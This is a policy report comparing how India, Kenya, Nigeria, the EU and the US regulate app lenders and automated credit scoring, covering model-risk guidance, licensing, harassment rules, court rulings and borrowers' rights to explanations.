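In July the RBI also proposed rules on the data that firms feed into their models. The rules would require a board-level data committee and a single authoritative source for each item of data, and would also cover data-sharing with outside firms, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). The draft model guidance leaves the data used for development to each lender's data-governance processes, so the data rules could do more than the guidance to improve the accuracy of credit scores. The RBI took comments until 17 August.

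### The guidance of 3 December 2026

The RBI issued the final guidance about five months after the draft. The main points reported in EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) match the June draft, which gives more detail. The starting principle is that a firm is accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, whoever built it.

**Risk tiers.** Each firm should sort its models into tiers based on their importance to the business and to consumers, their complexity, and any regulatory considerations. For AI models, the June draft adds how much the firm relies on the model's output and how much the model decides on its own. Firms should review the tiers at least once a year. If an NBFC approves nearly all its loans with a machine-learning score, the model is important, complex and largely autonomous, so the NBFC could hardly justify placing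 it below the highest tier. A simple scorecard with ten inputs that decides the same loans should probably be in the highest tier too.

The risk management committee of the board should approve any high-tier model. Under the June draft, it should also review the validation report first, so directors would have to sign off on a scoring model before it is used to refuse anyone. More junior staff can approve other models. The 2024 draft would have sent every credit model to a committee, which might have overloaded directors with minor changes.

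**Independent validation.** Someone who did not develop the model, and neither owns nor uses it, should check that it works. In the June draft, this happens before and after the lender deploys the model, after changes to it, and then at intervals the lender chooses. The validator examines the data, assumptions, design and results. The report should reach the committee, or the body it has delegated to, within three months of the validation. That is slow for short loans, since a lender making one-month loans can lend the same money three times in that period.

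**Purchased models.** The lender should validate a purchased model itself, even if the seller supplies a certificate. Under the June draft, the contract should give the lender enough technical documentation to do so, and give both the lender and the RBI the right to audit. The board committee should monitor these models more closely, whatever their tier. If the seller of an AI model refuses to disclose enough about it, the lender should identify the risks and reduce them, for example by limiting how it uses the model. A seller with a popular product can therefore withhold information, leaving the lender to decide how much to rely on a model it does not understand.

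A lender can do much of this checking without seeing the model's code. It can run the model on its own past borrowers and compare predicted with actual defaults. If the model predicts that 5 per cent of a group will default and 12 per cent did, it is wrong for this lender, whatever the reason. This works less well for a new NBFC with few past loans, which is also the kind of lender most likely to buy its model from someone else.

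Each lender has to test a bureau score on its own customers, because a score that works well for salaried borrowers in cities may work badly for farm workers. Hundreds of lenders may end up checking the same score separately. The bureau, which the guidance also covers, could run the checks common to all lenders once and share the results.

**Override and shutdown.** People should be able to intervene in an AI system, override it, suspend it or turn it off. The June draft includes "kill-switch arrangements" among the controls. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) took this to mean that no AI model should run unless the lender can stop it immediately. To replace a scoring model that has been stopped, the draft suggests manual work, a substitute or a back-up, but only another model is realistic for a busy app. The draft doesn't call for the lender to reconsider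 applications that the faulty model refused.

The guidance also warns about automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the software recommends. Suppose an app receives 10,000 applications a day. At five minutes each, checking them all would take more than 100 full-time staff, who would soon be accepting recommendations without looking properly. One person could properly check a random 1 per cent in about a day. The June draft allows either full or sample checks, along with periodic reviews of the model's decisions.

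### Whether lenders have to follow it

The guidance is probably not binding in itself. The 2024 draft used "shall" almost throughout and cited the RBI's powers under three statutes to give directions to lenders. The June 2026 draft uses "should", cites no such powers and describes its purpose as "to assist" firms. If it conflicts with any of the RBI's Directions, the Directions prevail. It also replaces part of an earlier guidance note on credit risk, not a direction. The RBI's *Guidance notes* page lists such notes separately.

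| | August 2024 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Shall" | "Should" |
| Legal power cited | Three statutes | None |
| Models covered | Credit decisions | All |
| Credit bureaus | Not covered | Covered |
| Committee approval | Every credit model | High-tier models |
| Repeat validation | At least yearly | At intervals the lender sets |
| Bias | Outcomes must be unbiased | Lender should assess fairness and reduce bias |
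| Deadlines | Three and six months | None |

The RBI chose broad guidance over legally binding rules, and there is a reasonable case for that choice. A single text now covers lenders from the State Bank of India to a ten-person NBFC, and tools from a pricing spreadsheet to a chatbot. Binding rules with that scope would have been either vague or far too strict. Guidance is also easier to revise as the technology changes, and the RBI has said it may add further requirements for AI.

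The RBI could have kept a short binding rule for credit decisions, which it had already drafted, and issued guidance for the rest. Large banks tend to follow guidance because inspectors visit them regularly and they want to stay on good terms with the RBI. An NBFC that rents out its registration is not in the habit of following guidance, and its borrowers need the protection most. The guidance is still new for these companies, because the 2002 credit-risk note it partly replaces was addressed only to commercial banks.

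Guidance can still have consequences, because an inspector can ask an NBFC for the list of its models, the validation reports and the committee's minutes. The RBI's Directions do require due diligence on LSPs, and a lender with none of these documents would find it hard to show that it had done this for an LSP that scores its borrowers. The RBI could also use its outsourcing rules, as it did against X10, if a lender left its credit decisions to a purchased model. A company with as few staff as Kudos could not supply a validator separate from the model's owner.

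The RBI would find it much harder to fine a lender purely for a biased or badly tested model of its own, because no binding text on digital lending forbids such models.

### What a refused borrower can do

If an app refuses the worker in Pune, who has never missed a payment, the June draft does not require the lender to give reasons, reconsider the application or have a person review it. A lender "should not use any model that harms consumer", but the RBI does not define harm, and a lender could argue that refusing a loan is not harmful.

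The draft also gives customers two smaller protections. It says lenders should handle complaints about consumer-facing models through their complaints process, so the worker can at least complain about the score to someone whose job includes answering. It also says lenders should tell customers when they are interacting with an AI system and let them ask for human help. This second provision seems to be written with chatbots in mind. Even if it applies to an app that displays a refusal, the person who answers need not have the power to change the decision.

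Older rules help in some cases. The RBI's fair-practice code for banks has long required them to give the main reasons for rejecting an application in writing, but its code for NBFCs had no such requirement. Even a bank could comply by citing a low internal score, from which the applicant would learn very little. The worker can also get a credit report and have mistakes in it corrected, which helps if the bureau's data was wrong, but not if the model gave too much weight to something true. The RBI's 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded complaints about a lender's commercial judgement, an exclusion that would cover most refusals.

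From May 2027, India's general data protection law will require organisations to keep personal data complete and accurate when they use it to make decisions about people. It gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision, unlike EU law and, for credit decisions, US law.

Cost is a weak objection to a duty to give reasons, at least for simpler models, because an app that already calculates a score can produce the main factors behind it for almost nothing. Another objection is that applicants could use the reasons to manipulate their scores. This is a real risk with some data, since an applicant could move money between accounts to imitate an income. There is no such risk with a reason like "two missed payments in the past year", which might lead the applicant to pay on time.

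### Does automated scoring widen access?

At a banking conference in August 2026, RBI governor Sanjay Malhotra argued for AI in lending, telling banks that it could approve loans that people would have turned down, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. He called AI "a capability to be responsibly harnessed", on the condition that the bank, not the algorithm, is accountable for the final decision, as Raj (2026) reports in *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* for Business Standard's Hindi edition.

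The argument is strongest for small loans. If a loan officer's time costs ₹150 an hour, an hour spent on one application uses a quarter of the ₹600 the lender earns on the one-month loan. For the worker in Pune, the alternative to a model is often no lender, rather than a careful human decision. The thin-file example above also shows how a lender could approve more people without taking on more bad risks.

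The evidence that this is happening on a large scale in India is weak. The 34 million loans that digital NBFCs approved between April and June are consistent with wider access, but someone who borrowed every month would be counted three times. Testing Malhotra's claim would require knowing how many borrowers had no earlier loan on record, whether the older methods would have refused them, and how many repaid.

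Approval doesn't always benefit the borrower, either. A lender can widen access by charging the third group an APR of 133 per cent, but some of those borrowers would be better off with no loan. Borrowers on what the Working Group called a "debt treadmill" also had access to credit. A useful measure of inclusion would count how many new borrowers had cheaper credit after a year or so, and how many had defaulted.

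Lenders could get better evidence fairly cheaply by lending to a random sample of the people they would normally refuse. In the five-group example, the lender loses an average of ₹430 on each loan to the third group, so lending to 400 people in that group would cost about ₹172,000. This would measure their default rate to within about three percentage points. If the rate were 5 per cent instead of 10, the lender would have found a profitable group of customers. Defaulting also harms borrowers, so the sample should exclude people who are very likely to default.

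### Bias and opacity

There is little direct evidence about bias in Indian credit scoring, so nobody outside the lenders can currently tell how common it is. No study seems to have compared how a lender's model treats men and women, or people of different castes, religions or regions, when they are equally likely to repay. The RBI's published sanctions do not mention a biased model.

There are good reasons to expect some discrimination from credit-scoring models. A model can treat people differently by caste or religion without being given either, because a postcode, a name or a type of job can carry much the same information. Many women have shorter credit histories because the family's loans are in a husband's name. A model trained on past borrowers may treat a short history as a sign of risk, even when it only reflects whose name the loans were in. Alternative data can help if a woman's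 own bank account shows regular savings, but it can make things worse if she shares a phone and an account.

One standard test for bias compares default rates among approved borrowers whose scores were just above the cut-off. If 3 per cent of the women and 6 per cent of the men default, the lender has been demanding a lower risk from women than from men, and could lend to more women without losing money. The comparison has to be limited to borrowers near the cut-off, because average default rates for all approved men and women could differ even if the lender held both to the same standard.

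A lender can do this for sex, which identity documents record. It is much harder for caste and religion, because lenders have no good reason to ask about them and the RBI's rule that apps collect only the data they need discourages it. A lender could use districts or postcodes as a rough substitute. The June draft asks lenders to carry out a "fairness assessment" of models that could treat some customer groups unfairly, but lets them choose the groups and the measure. The choice of measure matters because a lender that uses the same cut-off for men and women may approve them at very different rates, and may need different cut-offs to make the rates equal.

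Lenders don't publish approval rates by group, and refused applicants usually don't know why they were refused, which makes all of this harder to study. The International Banker article argues that because models make mistakes, applicants need to see how decisions are made and be able to challenge them. If 1,000 refused applicants contested their decisions and the lender reversed 300, the RBI would also have a measure of error that it now lacks.

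Credit bureau records may be the best way to find out whether applicants refused by one lender would have repaid. They show which lenders checked a person's file and, because lenders must report every app loan, what happened to the loans that person later obtained elsewhere. A researcher with access could find people whom one lender apparently refused and another accepted, and see how many repaid. The match would be imperfect, since some people withdraw their own applications and the second loan may have had different terms. But the study would cover many lenders, and the RBI, which supervises the bureaus, could commission it without waiting for lenders to volunteer.

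## Direct licensing of app lenders in Kenya and Nigeria

India chose not to license loan apps or the firms that run them for a lender. Kenya and Nigeria had similar abuses, but they require a company that lends through an app to get its own permission, from the central bank in Kenya and the consumer protection commission in Nigeria. *New regulations set to tame predatory digital lending practices in Kenya* (Osore, 2022) lists complaints of exorbitant interest, hidden prices, breaches of privacy and "debt-shaming tactics".

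There is no published evidence that Kenya or Nigeria copied India's rules or that India copied theirs, so they are best treated as parallel cases. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of the Central Bank signed (Digital Credit Providers) Regulations*, the governor of Kenya's central bank signed its regulations on 14 March 2022. That was nearly six months before the RBI issued its first guidelines, though the RBI's Working Group had already reported in November 2021. Nigeria's main regulations date from 2025 and could have drawn on India's, but nothing shows that they did.

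### Who needed a Kenyan licence, and how to get one

Kenya's parliament changed the law in 2021 so that the central bank could license "digital credit providers". The Central Bank of Kenya (2022) then issued regulations that barred anyone from running a digital credit business, or claiming to run one, without a licence. The regulations exempted banks, microfinance institutions, licensed savings cooperatives, and shops whose credit is incidental to selling goods. The exemption for banks is large because they supply many of the small loans that Kenyans take out through the mobile-money service M-Pesa.

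These regulations governed licensing until the Central Bank published replacements around the start of October 2026. An applicant had to be a company and to submit, among other documents:

| Subject | What the applicant had to provide |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholders' names; for anyone with 10 per cent or more, a certificate of good conduct, a tax certificate and a credit report |
| Money | Evidence of where the invested funds came from |
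| Pricing | The pricing model and its parameters |
| Data | Data protection policies and procedures |
| Technology | A description of the system, with independent assurance, and the contract with the telecoms or other platform provider |
| Customers | The terms of each product and a complaints procedure |

The ownership checks address the problem India had with rented licences. In Kenya, app firms like those behind Kudos would have had to apply for licences themselves, name their owners and account for the cash they lent. A licence-holder could not transfer or pledge its licence without the Central Bank's approval, and had to give 30 days' notice before a third party financed its lending. An owner could still evade the checks by dividing the shares among eleven people with about 9 per cent each, all below the threshold, unless the Central Bank discovered that they were acting for one owner.

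### The Central Bank's say over prices

The RBI judges an NBFC's prices after the loans are made. The Central Bank of Kenya set no maximum rate either, but lenders needed its written approval before they launched or altered a product or changed their "pricing model or parameters".

It is unclear how this approval requirement would work for prices set by machine learning. The Standard's *Central Bank rescues borrowers from fangs of digital loan sharks* describes the required filing as the interest rate and how the lender applies it, which is a price list. But if a lender retrains its model every week and each new version changes the price for thousands of applicants, the lender has arguably changed its parameters and would need 52 approvals a year. The 2022 text could also be read as letting the Central Bank approve a range of prices and the method for placing customers within it, and review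 only changes to those.

Kenya also limited what a lender could recover on an overdue loan to the outstanding principal, interest up to the same amount, and reasonable collection costs. A borrower who defaulted with KSh 10,000 of principal outstanding could therefore owe at most KSh 20,000 plus costs, however long the debt ran. India has no such limit. Kenya's limit applied only once a payment was overdue, so a lender could keep collecting fees without reaching it by selling the borrower an extension before the due date, which is the "debt treadmill" again. The calculation also restarted if the borrower resumed paying and then missed another payment.

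Kenya's disclosure rules were better than India's in one respect. The loan agreement had to state the total cost in shillings as well as the APR, whereas India's KFS puts the total in a worksheet.

### More than 800 applications, 281 licences

Lenders already in business had six months to apply for a licence, and those that applied could keep lending until the Central Bank decided. Central Banking's *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to 'cease and desist'* reports that 288 lenders had applied and ten had licences when the six months ended in September 2022. The other 278 applicants lawfully kept lending without a licence, while lenders that had not applied were told to stop.

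| Date | Lenders with a licence | Applications received |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 10 | 288 |
| April 2026 | 227 | – |
| July 2026 | 252 | More than 800 |
| End of September 2026 | 281 | – |

The July figures come from the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), and the latest total comes from Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). By July, fewer than a third of applications had led to a licence. The totals don't show how many of the rest the Central Bank refused, how many applicants abandoned, and how many are still pending.

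The Central Bank was supposed to license suitable applicants within 60 days of their applications being complete. Central Banking reports that missing paperwork was holding up the first 278 applications. Licensing has since sped up, with three batches between April and September 2026 accounting for 86 of the 281 licences. At that rate, roughly 14 a month, the remaining 500 or so applications would take about three years to clear if all were still live.

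More than 500 applications arrived after the first window closed. Only firms that were operating when the regulations began could lend while their applications were pending. An established lender with a record of harassment could therefore keep trading for years, while a careful new firm could not lend until it was licensed. Some transition was justified, because closing 278 lenders overnight would have cut off their customers. But the Central Bank could have set an end date, after which incomplete applications lapsed.

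The wait also made the public register harder to use. A Kenyan who looked up a lender and did not find it could not tell whether it was illegal or still waiting for a licence. India's list has a similar flaw.

### Phone contacts and fines

Kenya's 2022 regulations banned lenders and their agents from threatening borrowers, sending obscene messages, posting personal details online to shame people, and making unauthorised calls to a borrower's contacts. The ban on reading the contact list was narrower than India's, which applies whatever the purpose. A Kenyan lender could not open the list "for purposes of sending them messages" after a missed payment, but it could collect any information reasonably required to assess, approve, pay out or collect a loan, and could argue that its scoring model required the contacts.

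Akanji and colleagues tested approved apps and found that licensing had not kept intrusive ones out. Each applicant had to file a data policy and an independent assurance on its systems, but neither involves checking what access the app requests on a user's phone.

Much of Kenya's public enforcement over lenders' use of phone contacts has come from a separate authority, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. In 2023 it fined Whitepath, a digital lender, KSh 5 million over its use of phone contacts. The same year it fined Mulla Pride, the company behind the KeCredit and Faircash apps, KSh 2.975 million for using contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages and make calls. Data protection law suits these cases because the borrower's friends can complain themselves, even though they never had a contract with the lender. The equivalent duties in India's data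 protection law are not yet in force.

The Central Bank's own maximum fine under the 2022 regulations was KSh 500,000 (about US$3,800) for each violation, plus up to KSh 10,000 a day while it continued. The KSh 500,000 is roughly what the RBI fined Navi for calling borrowers at night. If the Central Bank counted each harassed borrower as a separate violation, the maximum for a hundred borrowers would be KSh 50 million. If it counted the whole campaign as one violation, the maximum would equal about 30 average loans, based on the average of KSh 16,341 in Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341*. The Central Bank could also suspend or revoke the licence, which was the more serious threat.

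### Kenya's wider rules of 2026

The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) concedes that, despite some gains, "many challenges" continued to weaken the 2022 framework. One was confusion about which lenders it covered. Parliament had meant to cover every lender that takes no deposits and has no other regulator, but the word "digital" led some to think otherwise. A 2024 amendment replaced "digital" with "non-deposit taking".

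The Central Bank of Kenya published draft regulations for non-deposit-taking credit providers on 7 August 2025, according to Afriwise's *The Draft Central Bank of Kenya (Non-Deposit Taking Credit Providers) Regulations, 2025*. Under the draft (Central Bank of Kenya, 2025), a lender needs either a licence or a registration, and may later convert a registration into a licence. The final version also includes an enforceable code of conduct.

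Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* reports steep fee increases and a KSh 1 million fine for paying the annual fee late, which was not in the draft. The fine is 50 times the KSh 20,000 annual fee under the 2022 regulations and twice the old maximum penalty for a single act of harassment.

Another change is that lenders apply repayments first to the principal, then to fees, and last to interest. Suppose a borrower owes KSh 10,000 of principal at 10 per cent a month, plus KSh 1,000 of interest, and pays KSh 5,000. If the payment covers interest first, the remaining principal is KSh 6,000 and the next month's interest is KSh 600. Under the new order, the remaining principal is KSh 5,000 and the next month's interest is KSh 500, as long as the lender cannot charge interest on unpaid interest. The industry finds the wording unclear, according to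 Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*.

### Nigeria's registration and the court case

Nigeria gave oversight of app lenders to the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which is not a banking supervisor. In 2022 it issued an interim framework requiring digital lenders to register and ordered the removal of rogue loan apps from the Google Play Store, according to an article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' publications.

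Nigeria's permanent regulations took effect on 21 July 2025, according to Afriwise's *Key Highlights of the Digital Electronic Online or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations*. The Commission's chief executive, Tunji Bello, announced them six weeks later. A lender that does not register risks a fine of ₦100 million, according to Emejo's (2025) *To Curb Sundry Abuses, FCCPC Issues Regulations on Online, Digital Lending Practices*. That is many times Kenya's maximum, though its effect depends on whether the Commission can find the lender.

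According to the law firm Templars, the rules cover loan apps, buy-now-pay-later credit, loans built into other services, and advances of phone airtime and data. Lenders face stricter standards on disclosure, governance and collections. The platforms that host them also have duties, which gives the Commission legal authority over app stores that doesn't depend on the stores' own policies. Lenders had to comply by 5 January 2026, after which the Commission planned to restrict the operations of those that hadn't and remove their apps. The lawyer Seun Timi-Koleolu reports that the Commission issued explanatory guidelines on 18 November 2025, 48 days before the deadline.

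The challenge came from the airtime business, which advances airtime to customers who have run out and recovers it, with a fee, from their next top-up. The Wireless Application Service Providers Association of Nigeria (WASPAN) sued, arguing that telecoms services fell under the authority of the Nigerian Communications Commission. A judge at the Federal High Court in Lagos restrained the FCCPC from enforcing the regulations while the case ran. By early June 2026 the FCCPC was publicly explaining the suspension, and P.M. News' *Regulatory Storm* (2026) carried its account.

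The suspension also made the register of approved lenders unclear. *FCCPC expands approved loan App list, raises total to 505* (Fabunmi, 2026) reported on 27 June that 505 digital lending companies now had full approval. The next day, the Commission denied expanding the list and said the framework for such approvals was suspended (Fabunmi, 2026, *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria’s licensed loan App list*). There is no reliable count of approved lenders for late 2026.

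On 20 July the court dismissed the suit and upheld the regulations, and the Commission resumed enforcement (Suleiman, 2026, *FCCPC resumes digital lending regulations as court upholds powers*). The judge held that the two commissions have complementary powers, and that the FCCPC's extend to an airtime-credit market worth an estimated ₦400 billion (allAfrica, 2026, *Court Upholds FCCPC's Powers to Regulate Over N400bn Consumer Airtime Lending Market*). Within two days WASPAN had appealed and asked for a new injunction (Agbo, 2026, *WASPAN challenges FCCPC’s digital lending powers at Court of Appeal*). *Court Ruling Casts Doubt over Legal Status of Five Firms* (ThisDay, 2026) also raised a question about firms the Commission had already approved. No later ruling appears to have been published, so the regulations seem to be in force but under appeal.

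Including airtime credit was defensible, because airtime credit is a small, short-term loan with a fee. But it gave the regulations a well-funded opponent that could appeal to a rival regulator, and the resulting suspension also covered loan apps unconnected to the dispute. Kenya's central bank acted under a specific Act of Parliament, and the RBI gave orders only to companies it already supervised. A regulator that relies on general consumer law might do better to start with cash loans and add similar products later.

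### The three systems side by side

| | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission | The bank or NBFC behind the app | The company that lends | The company that lends |
| Checks before launch | The lender certifies its own apps | The Central Bank reviews owners, funds, systems, pricing and each product | The Commission approves the lender |
| Direct power over the app firm | No, unless it is itself the lender | Yes, if it is the lender | Yes, and over host platforms |
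| Control of prices | After the event, lender by lender | Approval in advance | Mainly disclosure |
| Main delay or interruption | Years between misconduct and sanction | Years in the queue for a licence | Court suspension in 2026 |

Direct licensing makes the most difference when a regulator has to act against the company running an app. In the X10 case, the RBI could cancel only the lender's registration. In a similar case, Kenya's central bank could revoke the app company's own licence and disqualify its directors from every licensed financial institution in the country. It could also order a lender that lost its licence to give customers their records, or let it stay open long enough to wind up.

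Kenya's approach differs less from India's when several firms share the work of lending. Kenya licenses the lender, so a company that only sells a credit-scoring model or collects debts does not need a licence. The Central Bank has to regulate that company through the lender, much as the RBI does.

Direct licensing is also slow. Vetting the 442 apps on the RBI's early list at Kenya's 2026 pace would take about two and a half years. The RBI has more staff, but it would also have to keep reviewing the apps after approval.

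India, Kenya and Nigeria do not publish how quickly unlicensed apps return after removal. In July 2026, more than four years after licensing began, Kenya's central bank was still urging people to report unlicensed apps (Kamau (2026), in *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps*), so some were clearly still operating. In all three countries, Google requires loan apps in its store to hold the local permission, but this check does not cover app files sent by link. A regulator could measure how quickly apps return by recording the bank or mobile-money account behind each app it removes and noting when an app next uses that account.

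### Harassment, prices and access to credit

There is little evidence on whether borrowers are better off. Neither country seems to have published comparable counts of harassment complaints from before and after its rules. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Mulla Pride was fined in 2023, after Kenya had banned such messages. Nigeria's commission was still citing longstanding consumer complaints when it announced its 2025 regulations, three years after the interim ones. In Akanji and colleagues' tests, Nigeria's approved apps broke national rules on phone data slightly more often than Kenya's.

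Kenya's central bank ought to have the best price data of any regulator discussed here, because every licensed lender had to file its pricing model. Publishing the median APR by loan length for each year would show whether approval has made loans cheaper. The bank's impact statement for the new regulations gives no figures on prices, harassment or access. The statement's section on costs and benefits is mostly about banks that break banking law, and appears to have been carried over from another document.

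Access is the one area with figures, and they show rapid growth, so licensing has evidently not stopped app lending. Licensed lenders held KSh 110.1 billion of loans at the end of 2025, nearly double the year before, according to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026). By June 2026 the total was KSh 153.8 billion (The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year*, 2026). Kipkemoi's *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders* (2026) reports 8.37 million loans worth KSh 150.56 billion in May, or about KSh 18,000 each.

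But some of this growth is existing loans that entered the total when lenders operating on pending applications got their licences. Loans rose by 40 per cent between December and June, while the number of licensed lenders rose from 195 to 227, so the average lender's loans grew by about 20 per cent. If the new licence-holders were of typical size, their addition accounts for a little under half of the increase.

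More lending does not necessarily mean better access. Business Daily's report on average loan size also found that more Kenyans were borrowing for food and school fees. A loan for school fees may be worthwhile, but someone who borrows for food every month is probably in financial trouble. The Central Bank could tell these cases apart fairly easily, because licensed lenders report both good and bad repayment records to credit bureaus, and those records would show how many borrowers took a new loan within days of repaying the last one.

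## Credit-scoring duties in the European Union and the United States

India, Kenya and Nigeria mainly regulate the company behind a loan app. The European Union and the United States also license lenders, but they have gone further in regulating the credit decision itself and in giving rights to refused applicants. American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The EU's newer rules come from the general data protection law, a consumer credit directive that began to apply on 20 November 2026, and the AI Act, whose main duties for credit scoring start in December 2027.

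### Two court rulings on automated scores

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that significantly affects them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can still automate the decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant get a human involved, give their view and contest the decision.

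In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit, as its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains. The judgment, quoted in the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, says that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and arose after members of the public challenged a data protection commissioner's refusal to act against it. Before the ruling, credit bureaus argued that they only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions, while banks could not explain scores they had not calculated.

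The ruling is hard for credit bureaus to apply because the test depends on how their customers use the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law commentary site, notes that the court relied on the German judges' finding that a poor SCHUFA score almost always led to refusal. If one bank refuses 95 of every 100 people below a certain score and another refuses 40, the same score may be a decision at the first bank and only evidence at the second, and the bureau may not know which.

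The second case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and in October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough. The firm then gave her no further information, and the dispute over enforcing the ruling went to the Court of Justice.

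*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, requires the credit-scoring firm to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the applicant, CK, to understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation can be shorter than what an expert appointed by the Austrian enforcement court recommended, which was the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores to check it against. A complex formula would not satisfy the duty, because most people could not follow it. The Court of Justice suggested telling the applicant how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

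Dun & Bradstreet mainly objected that its method was a trade secret. The court replied that a firm that makes this objection must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally let trade secrets defeat requests for access. Review by an authority or court is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the authority having staff who can understand a scoring model. The applicant also has to wait, and in CK's case more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the European one.

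### The new Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives applicants similar rights without requiring them to show that software made the decision alone. These rights apply whenever a lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee click "approve" at the end. The directive also covers loans as small as those on Indian apps, because it drops the 2008 directive's exclusion of loans under €200.

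A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must say so and explain how to get a human assessment and contest the result. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The directive also bars lenders from basing the check on sensitive data such as health or religion, and from taking information from social networks. The social network rule resembles the RBI's ban on reading phone contacts, since both exclude a source of data regardless of its predictive value.

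Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and details such as the deadline for a review may differ between countries. The law has applied for only a few weeks, so there is no useful evidence yet on how many consumers ask for a review or how often the reviewer changes the decision.

### The AI Act's duties for credit scoring

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and closely regulates others that it calls "high-risk". Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, unless lenders use them only to detect financial fraud. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on "social scoring" does not cover ordinary credit scoring if it relies on relevant financial data rather than unrelated information about people's social lives. A lender that scored people by who was in their phone contacts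 could come close to violating that ban, which has applied since February 2025.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A scoring firm that sells its model to a bank is a provider, and the bank is a deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers providers outside the EU, so the Act would bind a firm in Bengaluru that sold its model to a bank in Vienna.

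| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Monitor the system; suspend it and report serious risks |
| Data | Use relevant, representative training data and check it for bias | Make sure the input data it controls suits the purpose |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
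| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent, trained people to do so |
| Registration | Enter the system in an EU database | None for private lenders |
| Rights assessment | None | Assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use |
| Applicants | Give the deployer instructions that let it interpret the results | Tell applicants about the system and explain decisions on request |

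The rights assessment covers who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. Most private companies do not have to write one, but *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note on the Act, lists deployers of creditworthiness systems among those that must. The lender must also send the results to the supervisor, which for banks is normally the financial regulator.

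These duties do not amount to licensing, because the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system, much as an Indian lender certifies its own apps for the RBI's list. The penalties are much larger than in India, however. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

**Purchased models.** The EU is also stricter than India with firms that supply models. In its guidance, the RBI tells lenders to get documentation through their contracts and to manage the risk if the seller refuses. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a firm that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the necessary information and technical access, and can be fined if it does not.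 But a company that has said its AI must not be turned into a high-risk system does not have to help anyone who does so anyway. A lender that used a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants could therefore take on all the provider's duties without getting any documents from the chatbot's maker.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of software that is not high-risk: software that values collateral, monitors existing loans, handles complaints about refusals, or sorts customers for marketing, provided the sorting plays no part in judging their creditworthiness. That condition will be hard to enforce in a loan app. If an app shows its offer only to people predicted to repay, the others never apply, so no lender refuses them or owes them an explanation. The Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft in August, according to the lawyer Jade Kowalski (2026).

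Older credit scorecards may also fall outside the EU's AI Act. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude established methods such as logistic regression in at least some uses, and many lenders still score applicants with these methods. The RBI's guidance covers any model, including a spreadsheet. That makes more sense for credit, because a refusal affects the applicant the same way whether the formula is simple or complex.

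The Commission also treats a bureau that runs a scoring system as the system's deployer, even when another company uses the score to decide. The duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer that made it. If the bureau deploys the system and a bank makes the decision, each could claim that the other must explain it. The court had to close the same gap in the SCHUFA case.

The duties in the table were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed most of them, along with the definition of high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* explains that the Commission had first proposed linking the start to the availability of standards. Parliament and the member states chose a fixed date, so lenders know when they must be ready.

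Lenders can fairly complain about being asked to meet standards that do not exist. But the Act exempts systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 could run it for years without most of these duties. It would have a reason not to improve the model, which would probably become less accurate as borrowers and the economy changed. Regulators will have to decide whether routine retraining on new data counts as a significant change. If it does, most lenders will come under the Act fairly soon.

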